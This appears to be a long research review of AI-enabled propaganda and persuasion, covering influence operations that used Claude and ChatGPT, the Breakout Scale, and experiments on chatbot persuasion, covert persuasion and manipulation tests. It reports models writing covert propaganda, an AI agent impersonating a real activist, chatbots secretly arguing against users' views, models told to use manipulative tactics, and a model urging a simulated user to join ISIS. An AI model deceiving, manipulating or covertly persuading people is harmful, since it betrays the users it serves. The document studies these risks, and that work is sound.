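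AI let very few people produce animation fast enough to keep up with the news. A representative of Explosive Media told the BBC that the team had fewer than ten members. They were finishing one video within minutes of an announcement by Trump, according to Ars Technica, and published another about the ceasefire before any official had announced it. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher interviewed by the BBC, argues that models trained largely on Western data also help foreign propagandists tailor material to Western audiences.

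It is much harder to say how many of the views were due to AI. Explosive Media changed its language, format and tone at the same time, just as the war drew worldwide attention. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab credits the humour with drawing in people who would normally ignore war news. NDTV reported that animated videos came from both sides of the war, but no one has published a count of the ones that failed to spread.

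For some time, it was also unclear who made the videos. Explosive Media presented itself as independent, but its representative admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". RRM Canada later linked the outlet to the Iranian state through a presenter who had worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, a senior security official, during Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign. RRM Canada also found a growing number of imitators, and in July the New York Post reported that someone living in the United States had made viral Lego-style videos praising Iran, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026). Some of the audience attributed to Iran may therefore belong to sympathisers and people chasing views.

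YouTube banned Explosive Media's account, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026). By then other accounts were also posting the videos, and the BBC found that new accounts appeared about as quickly as platforms closed them. One advantage of person-to-person spread for a propagandist is that once enough people have copied a video, it can survive without the original account.

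### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely have good view counts for covert campaigns, so they often use the Breakout Scale, a system from the Brookings Institution that grades a campaign by how far its material spreads beyond its own accounts. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it either appears on several platforms without catching on or catches on with outsiders on only one. In Category Three, it catches on with outsiders on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media pick it up, and in Category Five, prominent public figures amplify it. In Category Six, the campaign leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

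The scale is useful because outsiders can check where a story has appeared even when they can't see its audience. But it is a poor guide to audience size. A false story that a small local radio station repeats can rank above a video that millions of people watch on a single platform. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the content.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

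| Operation | What the operators made with Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| French advertising agency's fake news network | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 websites | Two |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter-targeting system, software for about 1,000 fake accounts, fake news site | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Articles, videos and live chats | Two |
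| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, personas and articles in six languages | Three |
| Fake news in rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | Reports, target lists and testimony for the UN | Three |
| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, articles and posts | Four |
| Russian state media | Articles and text for broadcast | Not rated |

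The Malaysian case shows that a large network can achieve little. An Istanbul technology company sold the platform as a "military-grade" political tool. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached authentic communities. The operators' dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. Such figures may not represent people, since one request to the system was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

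The French network's 8,913 articles appeared in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but most of the articles got little visible engagement. At the rate Goel and colleagues found on Twitter, that many posts would produce about two cascades of 100 members, though new accounts without real followers would probably produce fewer.

The Iranian operations in Category Three involved three state-aligned institutions, which used Claude to write doctrine manuals, plan campaigns and turn government bulletins into articles that seemed to come from independent writers. Anthropic does not link these operations to the Lego-style videos. One institution paid to promote its material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic saw the content circulating on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, but gave no audience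 figures. People who follow such channels presumably agree with much of it already.

The Russian operations had a much easier route to an audience. Four people used Claude to translate, rewrite and caption material that state outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, then published. The published items that Anthropic could match to this work ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator prepared daily material for an FM station, and local news outlets carried some of it. Claude increased each employee's output, but the stations and channels already had their audiences.

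Anthropic concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that content had the widest reach when state media distributed it. A Category Three rating from Anthropic may indicate no more spread than a Category Two rating from OpenAI. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI describes Category Two as activity on several platforms with no breakout or minimal engagement, which seems to fit that operation better.

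### Borrowing an audience from the news

Until October 2026, OpenAI rated most of the campaigns in its reports Category One or Two. In a typical example, a network of fake accounts spread false claims about ChatGPT's handling of user data. OpenAI rated it Category One because the posts stayed on X and most got little or no engagement.

Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, did much better. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, its first high-impact ratings. Both campaigns got their material into news outlets that already had readers.

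The Russian group ran a supposed think tank in Latin America under the name of an invented director, and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It also spread forgeries, including an audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another forgery, released during protests in Bolivia in May, an employee of the state water company appeared to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. Fact-checkers and officials elsewhere in the region also responded to the group's stories, and these reactions are a large part of the case for the high rating.

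A denial is good evidence that a rumour reached officials, but weaker evidence that it reached the public. Governments sometimes deny a claim early to stop it spreading, and the denial can bring it to people who would not otherwise have heard it. Some of the other claims of success came from reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT for their superiors, whom they had strong reason to impress.

AI also played a smaller role in the think tank than the headlines suggest. The think tank employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT for fake documents and for office work, including discussions of pay, hiring and firing.

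The Iranian operation used AI more directly. It invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles on the war to real publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. An operation can therefore score a 4 on the Breakout Scale with a modest audience. This one got past editors, though many readers may have been indifferent to the articles.

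When OpenAI compared the methods these operators had tried, placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posting from fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A newspaper or radio station has a large audience, like the large account in the Twitter simulations, and it also lends the story some credibility.

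### Distribution or detection

Two explanations fit these cases. AI may have made propaganda cheap to produce but done much less to help distribute it, so most campaigns still fail for lack of an audience. Or investigators may be catching the clumsy campaigns and missing the good ones.

Differences in reach, as well as low ratings, suggest that distribution is the bottleneck. Posts from one batch seem to have done well or badly depending on which accounts posted them. Thousands of articles on new websites got almost no readers, while a few staff at state outlets had their text broadcast. If weak writing were the main obstacle, operators using the same models should have had more similar results.

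Explosive Media complicates this, because it started with a small audience and found a huge one within weeks. A recommendation system can show an unknown account's video to millions of people, so a propagandist doesn't always need an existing network. But the videos had advantages that a fake local newspaper lacks. They were funny, concerned the biggest news story in the world, and openly took a side. Covert operators can't easily get similar publicity, since attention from journalists tends to expose them. The bottleneck seems real for most AI-made propaganda, but the rare exceptions reach very large audiences, as one would expect when reach is heavy-tailed.

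The second explanation is also plausible. Suppose ten of 100 campaigns succeed, and investigators catch half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They will catch 45 failures and one success, so about 2% of the campaigns in their reports will be successful, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

Such a gap is possible for several reasons. An AI company sees only campaigns that use its own models, and Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once the material goes live. Anthropic's investigators spotted the French network after its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, a mistake a more careful operator would avoid. Some operators use other models. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggest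 that the campaign went ahead without it.

Early bans also keep ratings low. If Anthropic closes an operation's account before the operation has built an audience, a Category Two rating reflects the ban as well as the operation's abilities. Case selection pushes ratings up, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical ones. The campaigns it left out were probably even less impressive.

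Undetected successes are more plausible for small campaigns than for large ones. A campaign that reaches tens of millions of people is hard to hide. Journalists and government analysts found Explosive Media without an AI company's logs, although working out who paid for it took longer. A campaign that changes the tone of a few local Facebook groups, or involves private conversations with several hundred officials, could go unnoticed for years. The published cases are therefore fairly good evidence that covert AI-made content seldom reaches mass audiences, but poor evidence about small, targeted operations.

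### Groups of AI personas

Some researchers worry that coordinated groups of AI personas, often called swarms, could overcome the distribution problem. Older bots mostly repeated set messages, but a persona run by a language model can answer people, keep up a consistent character and adapt to a community. Many such personas can also work from the same instructions.

Such a group might gain an audience by making a post look popular, so that real users give it more attention and ranking systems show it to more people. False download counts had this effect on most songs in the sequel to Music Lab, and fake replies and reposts might have it under X's ranking formula. The personas could also join real communities and slowly gain followers, who would then see whatever the personas post.

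The second route is slow, and having many personas doesn't help by itself. A thousand personas with 50 real followers each can reach at most 50,000 people, the same as one moderately popular account. To match an account with a million followers, each persona would need a thousand real followers. The personas can't extend this reach by following one another.

Most evidence on whether coordinated AI personas are effective comes from simulations. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which simulated bots coordinate their posts and comments over many rounds. Developers have also begun to test models as campaign managers in closed environments. Neither kind of study includes real users, who can ignore the personas, so neither can show how large an audience the personas would win.

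In real operations, large groups of fake accounts have mostly interacted with each other. OpenAI found that in one network of China-linked personas, the only replies and reposts often came from other accounts in the network. The thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia and the 250 or more in the French network showed no sign of reaching a wider audience either. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI uncovered used thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, but they employed at least hundreds of people, so they were far from an autonomous swarm.

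Anthropic's case of the Iranian opposition network comes closest to the feared capability. Its operators shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had the agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in the activist's name. As far as Anthropic knows, the activist's contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

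This content spread differently from a viral video. The impersonated accounts sent one invented news headline to a little over 30 people at once, a tiny audience for social media, but those people thought the message came from someone they knew, and they could reply. Anthropic couldn't confirm how much genuine engagement the network's public accounts attracted, and nobody outside the network knows what the private conversations achieved.

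## How reach translates into changed beliefs and behaviour

Reach limits how many people a message can influence, but most of the people it reaches may ignore it, agree with it already or soon forget it. A simple model treats influence as the product of five factors:

people changed = N × a × p × d × m.

N is the number of people reached, and a is the share of them who pay attention. The persuasion effect, p, is the share of attentive people whose belief or behaviour the message changes. Of those changes, d is the share that last long enough to matter, and m is the share that involve people who can affect the outcome. In an election, foreigners, children and voters in places where one side is certain to win don't count towards m.

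Suppose a million people see a post, a fifth of them read it, and it changes the minds of 0.5% of those readers. That is 1,000 people, or 0.1% of everyone reached. A chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations, each with a 10% chance of changing someone's mind, would also change about 1,000 minds. Which matters more depends on who those people are and what their decisions can affect. If the chatbot talks to undecided voters in a close race and the post's viewers are spread around the world, the conversations may matter far more.

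In theory, doubling a message's reach increases its total persuasive impact as much as doubling its effect on each person who sees it, but reach varies much more in practice. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times more persuasive than average.

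Economists use similar reasoning in reverse to work out a persuasion rate from observed outcomes. They divide the difference in outcome between two groups by the difference in exposure, then by the share of people who were not already persuaded. If 41% support a policy in a town where a fifth of people saw an advert, and 40% support it in a similar town where nobody did, the rate is 0.01/0.2/0.6, or about 8%. The result depends heavily on the exposure figure. In *Blameocracy* (2025), which applies the formula to political rhetoric and donations, the rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have, but 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of them.

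### Why popular content may fail to persuade

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated, and for political posts they probably aren't. People tend to share posts they agree with, often with friends who also agree. Suppose half of a post's audience are supporters, who all read it, and half are opponents, of whom a tenth read it. The post changes the minds of 10% of the opponents who read it and has no effect on supporters. Multiplying the average attention (55%) by the average effect (5%) suggests that the post changes the minds of 2.75% of its audience, but the true figure is 0.5%.

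A post can also draw comments that increase engagement but reduce support for its cause. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, to show its Facebook posts to about a million users with supportive comments, opposing comments, one of each or none. Real users had written all the comments. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect. But in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

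A scorer trained on engagement could therefore learn to favour posts that provoke hostile comments, even if those comments reduce support for the poster. The result also suggests an easy tactic for opponents, who can comment under a popular post to reach its audience without building their own.

Changing attitudes may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A campaign that chose messages by their effect on opinion could therefore choose the wrong ones for collecting signatures.

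### What a single message can do

Most viral content is static, such as a post, a picture or a short video that can't respond to its audience. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 language models on ten US political issues, on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small lead seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Those models are now old, but newer ones already write coherently, so better writing may do little to make a short message more persuasive.

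PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of a Russian propaganda site. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on more topics, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as before.

Static messages can be quite persuasive when people read them properly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, a gap of 2.94 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The message alone must therefore have moved opinion by about 7 points. For GPT-4.5, the conversation's advantage was 52%. If people paid equal attention to both, a message would need only about one and a half times as many readers to match the conversations' total effect.

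But survey participants are paid to read, while a "view" on Facebook can last a quarter of a second. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Real campaigns tend to have small effects. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) found that online adverts raised knowledge by 1.23 points and other outcomes, such as willingness, by less. The adverts cost an average of $3.41 per person influenced.

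This discount for attention can reverse a comparison between adverts and chatbots. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, Claude chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and real campaign adverts. The researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter and adverts $100, but they deliberately assumed that adverts would keep only 1% of their survey effect while conversations would keep all of it. If adverts kept 14% of that effect, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

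Conversations are also hard to scale. When the researchers offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages.

Vaccine content on Facebook shows how far reach can outweigh persuasiveness. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) used experiments with 18,725 people to estimate the effects of 13,206 links. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view than unflagged sceptical links. But the unflagged links had so many more views that they lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Many of the unflagged links were accurate but misleading stories about rare deaths.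 Both estimates may be too high because they apply effects measured in experiments to people scrolling through a feed. The 46-fold gap is less sensitive to this problem, since discounting both estimates equally for inattention would leave the ratio unchanged.

### What makes AI conversations persuasive

The largest study of conversational persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

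| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A scorer choosing each reply, open models | 2.3 |
| A scorer choosing each reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The scorer worked much like those that select adverts and headlines. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and at every turn it picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. It raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models to imitate successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. A group with modest resources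 can therefore build a strong persuader if it has data on what changes minds, which is much harder to collect than data on clicks.

Personalisation never added more than one point, whether the models learned about a participant's views or also about their age, gender and politics. Appeals to moral values and a listening technique that canvassers use both did worse than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable factual claims in the conversation.

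The models' claims were often inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average setup made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

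Inaccuracy doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. If so, a developer could limit the inaccuracy by accepting a model that makes fewer claims, but a propagandist has little reason to do so.

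The same combination produced an estimated shift of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, partly because they had more room to move. When supporters share a political post, it is least likely to reach these people.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

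| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These are average shifts on a scale, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Among participants who began as opponents, 48% became supporters after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on which group of people they talked to.

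The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. Making the AI write shorter, slower replies had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

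This limits what the result implies for viral content. AI's advantage came from giving one person far more information than fits in a short post, over a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence. People may be harder to persuade when larger sums are at stake.

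### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these studies, people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service and had voters in three US states use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

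Covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500-a-month basic income by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The factor model helps explain this tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who had such a conversation as a result. That is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so missed exposure accounts for roughly a factor of two and weaker persuasion for a factor of five. Covert conversations typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones.

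Timing accounts for part of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to raise the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered it. Chances to discuss an election may be even rarer. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

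Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or use a model trained to persuade, neither of which the experiment included, but users would then be more likely to notice the bias.

### How long the effects last

Much of the effect of a conversation fades within weeks. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The immigration chatbot that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested raised support for a policy by about 13 points at first and by 5 points five weeks later. The effect of a video faded about as much.

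When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their 2026 study five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. At these rates, of the 1,000 people the chatbot changed in the opening example, about 400 would remain changed after a month and 150 after most of a year. Fading matters much less if the message arrives just before a vote or asks for money on the spot.

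Repetition might not make up for fading. The covert chatbot's effect showed no clear growth over eight weeks, and users who heard its arguments more than twice as often were no more persuaded. This contrasts with researchers' general assumption, noted by Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Persuasion*, that the effects of partisan media build up with repeated exposure. In an experiment with 845 people, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, repeated messages about climate change even reduced support for action among people who weren't well disposed towards scientific authority, though they increased it among those who were.

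Trust in the messenger may matter more than repetition. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which some participants had an incentive to follow assigned creators. Creators had larger effects on participants who found them trustworthy and felt connected to them, though these participants didn't seem to watch more. Participants rated the creators after watching, so some may have come to trust creators because they agreed with them. If trust does cause the larger effects, a network of AI personas would have to win people's trust as well as their attention.

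### Influence without changing minds

Some campaigns succeed without persuading anyone of a particular claim, for example by setting the agenda, which means getting people to think or talk about a subject. The forged recording about La Paz's water supply did this when the Bolivian government had to deny it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Such insertions can draw wide attention to a subject even if most users reject the claim. When the goal is to set the agenda, reach and news coverage matter more than the persuasion effect.

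Campaigns also use fake likes and shares to make a view look common, but these seem better at drawing engagement than at changing what people believe. *How many others have shared this?* (2022) found that people were more likely to like posts with higher share counts. But in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), the number of likes, shares and comments on a headline had no significant effect on how accurate people thought it was.

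Lowering trust may be easier than winning support for an alternative, since it only requires raising doubt. The misleading vaccine stories only had to make a rare danger seem likely. Provoking hostility can also be a goal in itself. In Donati and Song's survey, opposing comments made Democrats angrier than they made Republicans, so a comment can anger people who reject it. There is less experimental evidence on these effects than on persuasion, and little of it shows whether they last.

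### Whether reach or persuasion adds more

For goals that need only a small change in a very large public, or just its attention, greater reach currently adds more influence than greater persuasiveness. Posts can differ in reach by a factor of thousands, whereas the AI conversations were about one and a half times as persuasive as a static message or an elite debater. However, AI has contributed little of this reach so far. In the field tests, optimisation raised clicks by 1% to 14%. Even if the largest gain carried over to reach, it would add only 140 people to the 1,000 changed by the post in the example, far fewer than an existing audience or a rare hit can add.

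Persuasion adds more when the outcome depends on a few people or on a costly action, such as an official's decision or a donation. AI's contribution is clearer here because it outperforms skilled people and removes most of the labour. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take human persuaders about 2,300 hours. Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation for computing, which would come to $500 for 10,000 conversations. Recruiting participants cost far more, several dollars each in some trials.

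The two capabilities can also work together. If a post with a million viewers led them into conversations at the same rate as the $1 offer did, it would produce about 8,800 conversations. If each had a 10% chance of success, they would change nearly 900 people, almost as many as the post itself would. Most viewers would not be offered payment, so the real number would probably be lower.

The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience and a way to reach it. A 1-point shift among 100 million users would be a million people, although the eight-week experiment can't rule out that the true shift is zero. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content, and by letting states build their preferred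 narratives into the models people use.

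## What existing tests of AI persuasion and influence measure

AI companies and outside researchers test models for some of the abilities that influence requires. In some tests, researchers measure whether people's beliefs or choices change after they talk to a model. Others check only whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. In the newest kind, a model runs a whole campaign on a simulated social network. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

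### Nine studies of belief and behaviour

Most experiments on AI persuasion have dealt with politics and recruited people in Western countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants and tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind.

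They also tried to separate manipulation from other persuasion. By their definition, rational persuasion offers people relevant facts and sound reasons they can examine for themselves. Manipulation gets around people's reasoning, for example by exploiting their fears or misrepresenting information.

Each participant began by marking a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, this was their view of a policy, their preferred split of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or their preference between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

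- a conversation with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics;
- a conversation with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that the researchers had told not to deceive people or make things up;
- a set of flip cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

The conversations lasted at least five rounds. Afterwards, participants marked their position again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.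 The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with flip cards | Actions, compared with flip cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models strengthened and changed more people's views | More people signed the petition, with no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Both models strengthened and changed more people's views | More people staked their bonus, with no clear difference in requests for advice |
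| Health | The model told to manipulate changed more people's views, and the other model strengthened fewer | No clear difference |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The results show that a test on political issues can't replace a test on health. But the studies covered only one model, and it would take the same tests on several models to show whether a model that is unusually persuasive about politics also tends to be unusually persuasive about money.

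The weak health results also don't mean that the model failed to persuade people, because it was compared with flip cards that were persuasive material too. The cards showed invented reviews that favoured one supplement. A model that changes as many minds as the cards gets a result of zero, even if both change many.

The researchers counted someone who started on the opposite side from the model as having changed their mind only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. A move from 48 to 52 therefore counts, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

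Akbulut and colleagues also report large differences between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combine the three conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country revise an answer or part with a bonus, rather than how well the model persuaded them.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

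The studies measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how often people's beliefs or behaviour changed (its efficacy). To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They had compared this automated judge with human ratings only for policy conversations, so they did not use it for finance or health.

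The model told to manipulate used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a goal. The most common tactics included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in their effect on policy views, petitions or donations. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier finding that telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

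In the other two subjects, the instruction to manipulate did help on some measures. It strengthened more people's views about investments and changed more people's minds about supplements. Manipulation can therefore work, but counting manipulative replies is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. King adds that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, though this needs more research.

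The efficacy results count every change in belief or behaviour, including changes that came from a fair argument, so they are not purely a measure of manipulation either. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

Ethics also limits what these studies can test. Researchers can't try to talk participants into a ruinous investment or a dangerous treatment, so they used small sums and products that didn't exist. Participants had to stay in the browser window, so they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious or check what the model told them. The studies measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, when persuasion effects are largest. Every conversation was between a model and one person paid to take part, so the results don't show whether the model could attract an audience.

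### Whether a model will try

A model that could persuade people of something dangerous may refuse to do so. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI developed the Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts*, to test whether models are willing to try. They argue that failed attempts matter too, because a model that fails with one person may succeed with another, and persuasion is easy to repeat on a large scale.

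The test uses three language models. The model under test is instructed to persuade a user of some statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. A third reads the conversation and labels whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade, regardless of its effect on the user. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

The 600 statements fall into six categories of 100 each. Two categories, harmless facts and harmless opinions, show how the model behaves when little is at stake. The other four are controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as attacking strangers.

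Kowal and colleagues found that many of the models they tested would argue for harmful acts, including some acts that models always refuse to help with directly. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS. Jailbreaking, or bypassing a model's safety training, could make such attempts more common.

The group got different results when it tested newer models in February 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the test, without a jailbreak.

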